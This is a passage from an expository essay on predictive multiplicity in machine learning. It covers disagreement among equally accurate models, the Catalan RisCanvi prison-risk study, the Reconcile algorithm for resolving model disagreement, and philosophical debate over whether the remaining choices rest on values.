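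Procedural causes are choices and limits in how developers train models. A learning algorithm may stop early or start from a different random seed, and a developer may exclude the best model by considering only a simple class of models. A better algorithm or a broader class could reduce this kind of disagreement. The categories overlap because a random starting point matters most when the loss function has several low points.

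Of these causes, only the statistical ones reliably shrink with more data of the same kind. But even with unlimited data, the Rashomon set doesn't shrink to a single model if the margin stays fixed. If B's true error rate is 0.4 points higher than A's, enough data will reveal the difference, but B will stay in the set because it is within the one-point margin. The data then justify choosing A only for someone who cares about a difference of 0.4 points.

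George and colleagues describe a statistical cause of multiplicity that exists even if a developer's procedure always returns the same model from the same data. They call it observational multiplicity. For a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying, the records show only whether they repaid or defaulted. If some borrowers' outcomes had turned out differently by chance, the same procedure would have produced a different model. George and colleagues compare models from the same procedure even if their scores differ, unlike work on Rashomon sets, which compares models with similar scores from any procedure.

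They measure the effect by regret, the variance of a person's predicted probability when the outcomes in the training data are redrawn. Suppose a model predicts the share of similar past borrowers who repaid. If there are 25 of them and each had an 80% chance of repaying, the prediction typically varies by √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 percentage points. With 2,500 similar borrowers, it varies by 0.8 points. With 25 borrowers who each had a 98% chance, it varies by 2.8 points. Regret is therefore highest for people who have middling chances and few similar borrowers in the data.

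Nobody can make the same loan again to see whether it turns out differently. George and colleagues therefore fit a model, use its probabilities to simulate new outcomes for the same people, fit new models to the simulated data, and measure how much each person's prediction varies. This estimate of regret depends on the quality of the first model. They acknowledge that if that model gives everyone a probability of 0 or 1, the simulated outcomes never change and the estimated regret is zero.

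### The Catalan prison study

Singh and Castillo tested how much good models disagree in the case of RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to classify inmates as having a low, medium or high risk of reoffending. It uses 43 facts about each inmate, including 20 that can't change, such as age at first offence, and 23 that can, such as level of education. Prison staff use the risk level in evaluations that inform decisions about parole and prison conditions.

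To build a larger data set, Singh and Castillo turned the legal definition of reoffending into a computer program. An inmate counts as a reoffender if they return to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked samples of the program's labels and explained its mistakes until its labels fully matched theirs. The data set covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 39% of which were followed by reoffending.

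Singh and Castillo trained models on 10,135 of these releases and tested them on the 1,881 from 2019. They left out people released from 2015 to 2018 who didn't reoffend, because by 2019 nobody could have known that they would go five years without reoffending.

The models are simple scoring systems in which each fact adds a whole number of points. A sign of higher risk can never lower the score, so progress in rehabilitation can never count against an inmate. An optimisation program first searched for accurate models for four hours from each of ten random seeds. It then searched among models of nearly equal accuracy for those with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. With an accuracy margin of one point, this produced 78 models.

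Singh and Castillo also worked out how little such models could possibly agree. If r of K models are wrong about an inmate, the other K − r are right, so r(K − r) pairs disagree. For a given average error, the number of disagreeing pairs is highest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the inmates. Let μ be K times the average error, and δ the fractional part of μ. Then

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

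The baseline and models E and F in the five-person table have an average error of 0.2. With K = 3, μ and δ are both 0.6, so the lower bound on agreement is 1 − (1.44 − 0.24)/3 = 0.6, which is the value found there. These three models agree as little as possible because no two are wrong about the same applicant. The ten models from the first search had an average test error of 35%. For 78 models with that error rate, the lower bound is 54%.

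The measured agreement was 91%. For nearly 70% of inmates, all 78 models gave the same prediction, and most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off. The models gave very different numbers of points to the same facts, but they tended to be wrong about the same people.

The same results imply an ambiguity of about 30%, because at least one model gives a different prediction for three inmates in ten. Defenders of standard selection can cite the 91%, and critics can cite the 30%. The 91% is better for judging how much would change if the prison service swapped one of these models for another. The 30% is better for judging how many inmates could point to a good model that treats them differently.

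Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements reduced disagreement by ruling out many models that were accurate but didn't meet them. The type of search also matters. Unlike Marx and colleagues, Singh and Castillo didn't look for a model that would reverse each inmate's prediction, and they leave open how many inmates have one. They found an ambiguity of 30%, while Marx and colleagues got 10% from a standard program and 44% from a deliberate search, though the data and models differ too.

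### Giving each inmate the lowest risk

Singh and Castillo propose a lowest-risk policy for inmates on whom the models disagree. Each inmate gets the lowest score that any of the 78 models gives them, so they count as a likely reoffender only if every model classifies them as one. The table compares this policy with RisCanvi and with the average of the ten models from the first search. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for reoffenders and the accuracy for everyone else.

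| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Average model from the first search | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

RisCanvi's accuracy looks respectable only because it predicts that nearly everyone will stay out of prison, and most people do. Compared with the average model, the lowest-risk policy wrongly flags about 200 fewer of the 1,881 inmates but misses about 77 more reoffenders. So the lowest-risk policy is better if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

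Singh and Castillo defend the policy with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Inmates usually can't see how a model works, so they have little chance of showing that an equally good one would have given them a lower score. The policy gives them the lower score without requiring them to show this. It also had a higher balanced accuracy than averaging the models, picking one at random for each inmate, or using the highest score.

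Part of the policy's success may have little to do with disagreement between models. Only 29% of the test group reoffended, and the training data from 2015 to 2018 contained only reoffenders, so lowering scores was likely to correct mistakes. A higher cut-off for a single model might have had some of the same benefit. The policy also depends on how many models the developer collects, since adding a model can lower an inmate's score but never raise it. If the model class were flexible enough and the margin wide enough, everyone would count as low risk.

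### Forecasts that point in opposite directions

Disagreement can be much greater in other settings. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks of 19 designs to forecast 11 sets of data, including electricity demand, exchange rates and the price of Bitcoin. For each data set, they kept the models whose error was within 5% of the best. In one Bitcoin forecast, 75 of the 173 remaining models predicted that the price would rise over the following week, and 98 predicted a fall. In a forecast of electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of 332 models put the peak on the same evening and 167 on the next morning, so a power company's plans would depend on which model it used.

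Their most striking figure is that some pair of models moved in opposite directions on 84% of the steps in a typical forecast. But this figure uses the most divergent pair each time, and the largest value from three kinds of path: the forecasts, their later revisions and their errors.

Other figures from the study allow a fairer comparison with the Catalan models. At the average step, 20% of the models opposed the majority, so two models drawn at random agreed about the direction on at least about 68% of steps. At least one model dissented on 80% of steps. In the Catalan case, two random models agreed about 91% of inmates, and at least one model dissented about 30% of them. The forecasting models therefore disagreed more, though by less than one would infer from the 84% figure.

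The gap is partly due to what the loss function measures. The Catalan models were scored on the same yes-or-no predictions that Singh and Castillo later compared. The forecasting models were scored on how far each forecast was from the actual value, not on whether it got the direction right. If a price hardly moves, forecasts of a tiny rise and a tiny fall have almost the same error.

Albini and colleagues also prove that, under a limit on average error, two good models can differ more at a single step when the forecast is longer, because a model can concentrate its errors on a few steps. With squared error, the largest possible difference grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is five times as large for 25 steps as for one.

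The model classes differed too. Singh and Castillo compared one type of simple scoring system under strict requirements, while Albini and colleagues compared 19 designs with no such restrictions. Albini and colleagues also kept more models in the examples above, and each extra model adds another chance of disagreement. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither gives a general rate of disagreement for good models.

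### Whether larger models agree more

The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree. For example, two models that each get 95% of yes-or-no cases right can disagree on at most 10% of them. Checking whether models make the same mistakes is more informative than measuring how often they disagree.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 349 language models to one set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to a second set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

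*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Kim and colleagues report that larger models also have highly correlated errors, but the evidence about size is less direct than the evidence about accuracy. Companies often don't disclose how large their models are, and larger models are usually more accurate.

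Results from 2026 confirm that leading models share many errors, although they don't test the effect of size. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

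Models still disagree substantially on tasks where they are weak. In the legal research test described earlier, the two models that each passed about 31% of the questions had different results on a quarter of them, with one passing and the other failing. If their successes had been independent, they would have differed on about 43%.

Agreement between models doesn't show that the data support their answer. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) stress in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that models can agree and all be wrong. Ganesh and colleagues note that developers who follow the same conventions tend to produce models that behave alike, whether or not those conventions suit the task.

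Agreement among models can be worse than disagreement for the people affected. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

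## Whether more data and argument can remove the disagreement

Instead of choosing between models A and B as they stand, the lender could look at how the applicants they disagree about turned out, and correct whichever model did worse. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that this always works when two models differ substantially about many people. At least one of the models must conflict with data that the lender can collect, and correcting it lowers its error. If their proof is right, then when two equally good models disagree widely, the lender can produce a model that is better than either.

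### Probabilities for events that happen once

An individual probability is the probability of a one-time event, such as a particular woman dying within the next twelve months. Nobody can measure it, because she will either die or survive, and nobody can rerun the year.

To estimate the chance that a woman will die within a year, an insurer uses the death rate in some group she belongs to, called a reference class. But she belongs to many groups. The records might show that 2% of women her age die within a year, 5% of people with her blood pressure and 1% of people in her occupation. A group that matched her in every respect would contain nobody else, so the insurer has to ignore some facts about her, and its estimate depends on which ones. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

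A trained model gives each person a single figure, but the problem remains because two models can in effect group the same woman with different people. Developers can require a model's average prediction to match the observed rate in many groups at once, a property related to multicalibration. Roth and colleagues point out that two models can both meet this requirement and still disagree about many individuals.

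Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish estimating one person's probability from choosing a model that makes thousands of predictions. Data can't settle one person's probability. But when two models' predictions differ for some people, those people form a reference class, and if the group is large enough, anyone can measure how often the predicted outcome occurs in it.

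### The Reconcile algorithm on one group

Roth and colleagues' procedure, Reconcile, uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a prediction of 0.7 scores 0.09 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. On average, no model can score lower than one that gives the true individual probabilities. If A reliably scores lower than B, then B's probabilities can't all be the true ones.

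Suppose models A and B each predict the probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender tries them on 1,000 new borrowers. They agree on 800. For each of the other 200, A predicts 0.7 and B predicts 0.3. Of these 200, 110 (55%) repay, so A's predictions were too high by 0.15 on average and B's were too low by 0.25. The group has only one repayment rate, so the models could not both have been right about it.

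Adding the same amount to all of a model's predictions for a group, so that their average matches the observed rate, lowers its overall Brier score by

(the group's share of all people) × (the gap between average prediction and observed rate)².

For B this is 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125, and for A it is 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045. Reconcile makes the more valuable correction first, so it adds 0.25 to B's prediction for each of the 200 people. If the lender accepts differences of up to 0.2, the procedure stops there. If the lender accepts only 0.1, Reconcile then lowers A's predictions by 0.15.

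| | A predicts | B predicts | A's squared error in the group | B's squared error in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.2700 | 0.3100 |
| After correcting B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.2700 | 0.2475 |
| After correcting A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |

In real disagreements, A's prediction may be higher for some people and B's for others. Reconcile treats these as two groups, makes the most valuable correction, recomputes where the models disagree, and repeats.

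### What the theorem guarantees

The user chooses two numbers. The first, ε, is the largest difference between two predictions that still counts as agreement. The second, α, is the share of people at which disagreement becomes unacceptable. Reconcile continues until the models differ by more than ε for less than a share α of people. The theorem states that it needs at most

(B₁ + B₂) · 16/(αε²)

updates, where B₁ and B₂ are the models' starting Brier scores.

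If a share α of people are in dispute, one model gives the higher prediction for at least half of them. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one average is ε/2 or more from the observed rate. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. Reconcile rounds its corrections, which loses at most half of this gain, so the score still falls by at least αε²/16. Since a Brier score can't fall below zero, the updates must end.

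With α = 0.05, ε = 0.2 and two starting scores of 0.2, the limit is 3,200 updates. Each update improves a score by at least 0.000125, but the first update in the example improved B's score by a hundred times that minimum.

Roth and colleagues conclude that two people who accept the same data can keep disagreeing about many cases only if one of them refuses to improve a model that the evidence has refuted. This resembles Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people who have the same prior beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot agree to disagree. Unlike Aumann's theorem, the Reconcile algorithm requires the two people to share data but not prior beliefs.

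The theorem is consistent with the extensive disagreement Marx and colleagues found among linear models, because a corrected linear model is usually no longer linear and so falls outside the class they searched. According to Roth and colleagues, predictive multiplicity arises because developers restrict themselves to a fixed model class.

The corrections require new cases that neither model used in training. The number of cases depends on α and ε, but not on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each person. If the lender wants 95% confidence that the models will disagree about at most 10% of future applicants, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the paper's formula gives more than 50 million cases, because it allows for every sequence of corrections that thousands of updates could produce. If the lender knew that no run would take more than seven updates, the same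 reasoning would give fewer than 10,000.

A critic may then propose a third model, and a fourth. Roth and colleagues therefore describe a "contestable" model, whose owner also keeps a reserved set of cases for checking challenges. Anyone can challenge the model by naming a group of people. If the group is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is far enough from the observed rate, the owner must correct the model. Random noise in each check keeps challengers from gradually tailoring their claims to the reserved cases. The number of challenges that a reserved set can support grows exponentially with its size.

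### Tests on five data sets

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran Reconcile on COMPAS, on records of German borrowers, on crime rates in US communities, and on two data sets about Americans' incomes, house moves and commutes. They paired different types of model trained on the same data, and models of the same type trained on separate sets of people or on separate facts about them. A pair qualified if the models' errors differed by at most 0.05 and their predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of cases.

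In 4,517 runs, Reconcile never took more than seven rounds, although the theorem's upper limit ranged from 344 to 5,256. Disagreement on separate test records fell to zero in nearly every case. The models' minimum, median and maximum errors also fell on every data set. For data like these, the theoretical limit on rounds is therefore far higher than necessary, as is the requirement of 50 million cases.

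But "zero" disagreement only means that no two predictions for the same case were more than 0.2 apart. After the first correction in the lender's example, A predicts 0.70 and B predicts 0.55 for the same people, which would count as complete agreement. The pairs weren't always close in accuracy either. Predicting 0.5 for everybody gives a Brier score of 0.25, so a difference of 0.05 is substantial. And two models that use different facts about people are easy to improve, because each lacks information that the other has. Two models trained on everything the developer knows would be a harder test.

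Behzad and colleagues also used Reconcile to combine more than two models. They reconciled two, kept one of the results, reconciled it with a third, and so on. The final model's error was 0.032 lower than that of a majority vote and 0.012 lower than that of a randomly chosen model. On the crime data, where they averaged the models' predictions instead of taking a vote, the average's error was 0.130 lower than the final model's.

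The comparison with majority voting gave Reconcile an advantage because the Brier score treats a yes or no vote as a prediction of 1 or 0. In a group where 70% repay, predicting 0.7 for everyone scores 0.21, while a unanimous yes scores 0.30, which is worse, even though both lead to the same decisions at a cut-off of 1/2. Averaging is a fairer comparison because it also produces probabilities.

Reconcile did better than voting or averaging when some of the models were bad. Behzad and colleagues replaced the models one at a time with random guessers. Two or three guessers were enough to ruin the majority vote (or, on the crime data, the average), while the sequence of reconciliations kept its advantage until no real models were left. They also proved that each reconciled model's error is at most 4ε + 3α above the better starting model's. With their settings this margin is 0.95, which guarantees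 almost nothing, so the evidence for robustness comes from the experiments.

The order of reconciliation also affected the result. On one of the income data sets, the final error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. Two developers with the same models and data could therefore end up with different predictions, although they could then reconcile those too.

### Averaging, and agreement without reconciliation

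A simple identity explains why averaging is hard to beat. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, write D for the average squared difference between two models' predictions. Then

error of the averaged model = average of the two models' errors − D/4.

Among the 200 disputed borrowers, A and B start with errors of 0.27 and 0.31, and D is 0.4² = 0.16. Averaging their predictions gives 0.5, which has an error of 0.29 − D/4 = 0.25. Reconcile reached an error of 0.2475, so averaging does nearly as well without using any new outcomes. If any two models have the same squared error but disagree, their average has a lower squared error than either. Neither can therefore be the best possible model, although one of them can be the best in a class that excludes the average.

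The identity also limits how much good models can disagree. Some classes, such as linear regression, contain the average of any two of their members. If two models in such a class each have an error within 0.01 of the lowest in the class, their average can't have an error below that lowest value, so D is at most 0.04. The two models' predictions can still differ by a typical 0.2, even though their squared errors are nearly equal.

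The average of two neural networks usually can't be represented by a network of the same size, but it can be by one twice as large. Suppose that doubling the size would lower the smallest achievable error by only 0.001. Two networks that are each as good as any of their size then have a D of at most 0.004, which is a typical difference of about 0.06 between their predictions. Developers seldom pass up a large improvement from a somewhat bigger model, so Eaton and colleagues expect independently trained models to agree fairly well without reconciliation. They suggest this may help explain why larger models agree more.

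The result assumes that training finds a network close to the best of its size for the whole population, which a developer with limited data can't count on. The result also doesn't require the models to be accurate. If almost every available model is useless and doubling the size doesn't help, two developers will agree closely on bad predictions.

### Correcting a whole Rashomon set

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) extended the idea from pairs to larger collections of good models in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. They trained many models on each of four data sets and kept the 25 with the lowest validation error. Their main method repeatedly finds the pairs that disagree most and identifies which model in each pair predicts worse on the disputed validation cases. It moves that model's predictions partly towards the actual outcomes and partly towards the original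 average of all 25 models. The method keeps a correction only if it lowers the model's error on those cases, and then applies it to test cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction.

They counted any difference of more than 0.05 as a disagreement, a much stricter standard than 0.2. The table compares disagreement before and after reconciliation, and compares accuracy with that of a simple average of the 25 models.

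| Prediction task | Change in disagreement rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | −99.7% | +0.3% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | −99.8% | −0.7% |
| Moving house | −90.5% | +1.0% |
| Commuting time | −96.1% | +2.6% |

This is better evidence than the earlier tests gave that developers can remove disagreement among similarly accurate models with little loss of accuracy. But some of the agreement is built in, because the method pulls models towards a common average. A lender who used the average would also have been about as accurate on two of the four tasks.

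Reconciliation can't find an error that all the models share, because such an error causes no disagreement. To address shared errors, Haghighat and colleagues propose local patching, which compares each person with similar people in the validation data and shifts a model's prediction for that person if its predictions for most of the similar people were too high or too low. Used alone, local patching reduced accuracy on all four tasks, by 0.5% to 4.2%. Haghighat and colleagues think the neighbourhoods, which contained only five people, were probably too small.

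Local patching brought predictions closer to the outcomes of similar people, but the measure used, average absolute error, favors overconfident predictions. If 70% of similar people repaid, the error is 0.42 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.30 for a prediction of 1. Majority voting scored best on this measure in all four tasks, even though it lowered accuracy in two of them.

Their third method, outlier correction, is harder to justify. It finds training cases where the good models, on average, confidently predict the opposite of the recorded outcome, and reverses those records before retraining. This may fix clerical errors. But a borrower who repaid when the models predicted she would default may also be evidence that the models are wrong, and relabelling her as a defaulter destroys that evidence. Reconciliation also removed less disagreement after outlier correction, between 57% and 67%,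 than without it.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Roth and colleagues stress that Reconcile brings models into agreement without guaranteeing that they are right. They imagine a forecaster who knows only the date. Every day might have a 50% chance of rain, or God might have chosen half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Records of past weather would look the same in both cases, so no amount of such data could show which is right. Each update reduces a model's error, but Reconcile stops once the models agree, even if both are still far from the truth.

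People can therefore accept the result whatever they think a probability is. Roth and colleagues allow for a world in which every outcome is already fixed. Someone who agrees with Höltgen and Williamson that social data do not come from a true distribution could still use Reconcile to compare models on a specified set of people.

Agreement on probabilities can also make decisions worse. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) prove this in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* with an example like this one. Half of a hospital's patients are type 1, all healthy, and the other half are type 2, all ill. The hospital treats anyone whose predicted probability of illness is above 0.5.

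| | Type 1 (healthy) | Type 2 (ill) | Brier score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | half of patients |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | all patients |
| First model after Reconcile | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | all patients |

The second model predicts a higher risk than the first for everyone. Its average prediction of 0.5 matches the actual rate of illness, while the first model's average is 0.3. Reconcile therefore adds 0.2 to all the first model's predictions. The first model now has a better Brier score and agrees perfectly with the second, but the hospital treats every healthy patient and no ill ones.

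Du and colleagues propose a remedy, ReDCal, that also checks the groups that the decisions create. Among the people for whom a model recommends a given action, its average prediction must match the actual rate. In the example, everyone the model would treat is healthy, so the correction lowers their predicted risk from 0.6 to 0. In their experiments, pairs of models corrected with ReDCal agreed on nearly all decisions and had lower decision losses than pairs corrected with earlier methods. But users must first specify which actions are possible and how bad each mistake would be.

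### People who remain in dispute

Even after a successful run, the models can still disagree about a share of people just under α. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, one of the 1% about whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about nearly everyone else doesn't help him. The researchers reply that such people are few enough for an institution to give each case more time, or to use whichever prediction favours the person.

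People like Kasey may be few overall but still make up most of a small minority. If α is 5% and a minority makes up 4% of applicants, Reconcile can stop while the models disagree about every member of that minority. Roth and colleagues prove that two reconciled models' average predictions for any group differ by at most α divided by the group's share of the population, plus ε. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the limit is 0.3 for half the population. For a group of 5% it is 1.2, which guarantees nothing because predictions can't differ by more than 1. A lower α protects smaller groups, but the number of cases needed grows with 1/α³, so halving α requires about eight times as many.

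### When the corrected model must stay simple

A corrected model may also lose the properties that led its developer to choose the model class. To use the corrected version of B, the lender has to run both original models, check whether they disagree, and add the right amount. This is harder to explain to an applicant than a points system.

A correction can break a rule that both original models obeyed. In the Catalan study, a sign of higher risk could never lower an inmate's score. Suppose model A predicts a 60% risk for two inmates, while model B predicts 30% for the one with one earlier offence and 45% for the one with two. If ε is 0.2, only the inmate with one offence is in the disputed group. If Reconcile then adds 25 points to B's predictions for that group, his predicted risk rises to 55%, above the 45% for the inmate with two offences.

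Haghighat and colleagues suggest training a single interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions. This could restore simplicity, but several simple models may imitate those predictions about equally well, so it may again be necessary to choose among them.

### Disputes that the procedure cannot reach

Reconcile also requires both sides to agree on the outcome and the population. If one developer predicts rearrest and another predicts reoffending, a record of arrests can't refute the second model. Similarly, people could use the 2018 survey to reconcile Höltgen and Williamson's two income models, which were trained on different periods, only if they agreed that the 2018 population is the one that matters.

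People who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to do if they weigh defaults against lost customers differently, and more repayment records won't settle that disagreement. Reconciled models can also make the same prediction for different reasons, because Reconcile compares only their outputs.

Finally, Reconcile can resolve a disagreement only if the disputed cases occur in the data. The lender's debt rule and job-history rule agree on all its past records, so Reconcile would change nothing on new records of the same kind. The two rules would still give opposite answers about an applicant with high debts and a long career.

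## Whether the remaining choices must rest on values

The lender can't use its past records to choose between the debt rule and the job-history rule, but it still has to answer the applicant with high debts and a long career. Johnson and Dotan argue that non-epistemic values must play a part in choices like this one. But the lender has at least two other options. It may know something about borrowers, beyond what is in its records, that favours one of the rules, or it could toss a coin.

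### The missing step in the argument from underdetermination

Intemann (2005), in *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science*, wants to allow feminist values a role in good science but denies that underdetermination justifies one. Several philosophers had argued that because observations never single out one theory, moral and political values may settle the choice. Intemann distinguishes several possible meanings of this claim and argues that none of them justifies a role for such values.

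The claim that the remaining choices must rest on values could mean that values cause scientists to reason in certain ways. Gregory Pincus, who worked on the contraceptive pill, wanted to limit population growth. According to a study by Carol Korenbrot, this led him to emphasise the pill's benefits and play down its risks. Colleagues who cared more about women's health might have noticed the bias. A defender of value-free science can accept that values have this influence and that a mix of values among scientists can help to expose mistakes, because the values themselves are not a reason to believe a theory.

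The claim could also mean that values decide between theories that the evidence supports equally. Longino thought the evidence equally supported two accounts of human evolution, one about men who hunted and one about women who gathered. A feminist might then accept the account about women because it is politically useful. The philosopher Susan Haack objects that political usefulness isn't evidence that an account is true.

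On the most ambitious reading, values serve as background assumptions that connect observations with theories. If scientists needed moral assumptions to make that connection, their conclusions couldn't be value-free. But the gap between observations and theories shows only that scientists need some assumptions, and these might all be factual. Suppose the lender learns from other banks that people with long careers usually repay even large debts. That fact favours the job-history rule. If the lender knows nothing of this kind, it has no epistemic reason to prefer either rule, but it doesn't follow that it has a moral reason to prefer one.

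Haack's objection matters less to the lender than to an anthropologist, because the lender has to use one of the rules but doesn't have to believe it. The lender could adopt the debt rule to protect people from borrowing more than they can afford. That reasoning is fine as long as the lender doesn't tell applicants that its data favour the rule.

Intemann suggests looking for values in the content of theories and the aims of research instead. For example, some philosophers think the concept of disease has moral content, and some research has political goals. In machine learning, choosing the concepts and aims is part of defining the problem. A lender that wants to help people buy a first home has a different aim from one that wants only profit.

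### General rules and assumptions about the subject

Sterkenburg goes further than Intemann by describing the epistemic reasons that developers have. A 2024 version of Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* argued that underdetermination in general doesn't make learning algorithms value-laden. The version published in *AI and Ethics* in April 2026 still criticises the argument from underdetermination, but adds that developers inevitably rely on non-epistemic reasons too when they put their epistemic ones into practice.

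A choice can rest on values in the sense that values motivated it, or in the sense that people need values to justify it. Sterkenburg takes this distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward, who gives the example of a politician who owns a nursing-home company and votes to expand healthcare benefits for the elderly. The politician is motivated by the hope of profit, but inequalities in healthcare may justify the vote.

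Sterkenburg divides a learning algorithm into a rule for learning from data, which developers can use on many subjects, and a set of assumptions about the subject at hand. Epistemic arguments can justify the rule. The assumptions may have no ultimate justification, but a developer can have an epistemic motive for adopting them, the belief that they are true.

Bayesian learning is the simplest case. The learner gives each hypothesis H a prior probability p(H) and, after seeing evidence E, replaces it with

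p(H | E) = p(E | H) p(H) / p(E).

This formula is the general rule, and the prior probabilities contain the assumptions. Sterkenburg's example, adapted from Norton, is Haüy's principle that every crystalline substance has one characteristic crystal form. Suppose a salt could have form B or form C. A chemist is 95% sure of the principle and thinks that if it is false, each sample is equally likely to have either form. After seeing one sample with form B, the chemist gives the next sample a 97.5% chance of having form B (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5). Someone who rejects the principle puts the chance at 50%. They disagree because they have different beliefs about crystals, and neither belief is a moral one.

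Philosophers have several arguments for the general rule. One is that people whose degrees of belief don't obey the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Another is that such beliefs are less accurate than they could be. Johnson's argument relies on the social setting in which developers choose their methods. Sterkenburg replies that philosophers and theorists worked out the arguments for the general rule without a particular application in mind, and that developers in any setting can rely on them.

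Sterkenburg also accepts that the Bayesian case isn't purely epistemic. The argument about bets relies on a practical loss, and the argument about accuracy requires choosing a measure of accuracy, which some critics consider a practical choice. Developers also tend to use standard priors because others would take too much computing.

In classification, the general rule is empirical risk minimisation, which the learning guarantee justifies. The assumptions lie in the model class. Sterkenburg replies to Dotan that developers can choose a class because they expect it to contain accurate models for their problem. If the lender considers only rules under which a higher income never counts against an applicant, it may be wrong about borrowers, but its motive is still to predict accurately.

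This reply is convincing for assumptions based on knowledge of the subject, but it doesn't cover everything in the theory. Sterkenburg notes that theorists assume independent cases from one unchanging source partly because this makes the mathematics easier, and that the right size for a model class depends on how much data the developer has.

Moral values also could not give assumptions about borrowers or crystals the ultimate justification that Hume found missing. Sterkenburg points out that if they could, they would solve the problem of induction.

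Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, even objects to calling standards such as simplicity "values". People can choose their values, and two people with conflicting values may both be reasonable, but nobody can choose what will be a reliable guide to the truth. A community that predicted the future from animal entrails would make bad predictions, however much it valued the practice. Johnson could reply that the researchers in the Ambien case preferred the simpler assumption without having the background facts that Norton thinks such a preference should stand in for. Norton and Johnson would then disagree about how often people who prefer simplicity check that they have such facts.

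### The network that read postcodes

Sterkenburg's third case is LeCun and colleagues' network for reading postcodes, which takes an image of 16 by 16 pixels and chooses a label from 0 to 9.

LeCun and colleagues knew that people can recognise a shape by combining small features, that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere, and that a digit remains the same digit if it moves slightly. They therefore had the network apply the same small detectors all over the image, which greatly reduces the number of weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. For example, a detector that examines 5 by 5 pixel patches at 64 positions needs 25 weights if all positions share them, but 1,600 if each position has its own. LeCun and colleagues explained that fewer free weights meant a lower VC dimension and so a better chance of reading new digits correctly, which is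 clearly an epistemic motive for the design.

Other choices, such as the loss, had more to do with computing. The training method changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. The loss can't be a count of mistakes, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every predicted label, and therefore the count, the same. LeCun and colleagues instead minimised the squared difference between the network's ten output scores and their target values.

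A substitute like this can favour a different model. Suppose there are two possible labels and ten cases. One classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 in every case, while another gives it 0.99 in nine cases and 0.40 in the tenth. The first makes no mistakes and the second makes one, but the second has the lower average squared error (0.036 against 0.24).

LeCun and colleagues also had to choose the random starting weights and the function that each unit in the network applies to its input. Sterkenburg calls such choices "epistemically unforced", a phrase from the philosopher Wendy Parker, because no option is clearly best for reaching the truth. Researchers then choose partly for convenience and partly to save computation.

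Sterkenburg leaves open whether these practical reasons belong with ethical and social values. Other philosophers disagree about this, and the answer determines how much the concession matters. If saving computer time counts as a value, then every learning algorithm is value-laden, but a rejected applicant learns very little from that. Johnson's worry is about social and political values, and there is no sign of those in the digit recogniser's starting weights. Saving computer time can become a moral matter, for example if a faster method makes more mistakes about a minority, but anyone who claims this has to show it.

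More importantly, Sterkenburg also concedes that developers can't always separate defining a problem from solving it. The digit recogniser's designers used squared error partly because it fit what they wanted and partly because it worked with their training method. Sterkenburg thinks that decisions at different stages of a project plausibly affect each other, and that if they do, social and ethical concerns can also influence the design of the learning algorithm.

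### Leaving a tie to chance

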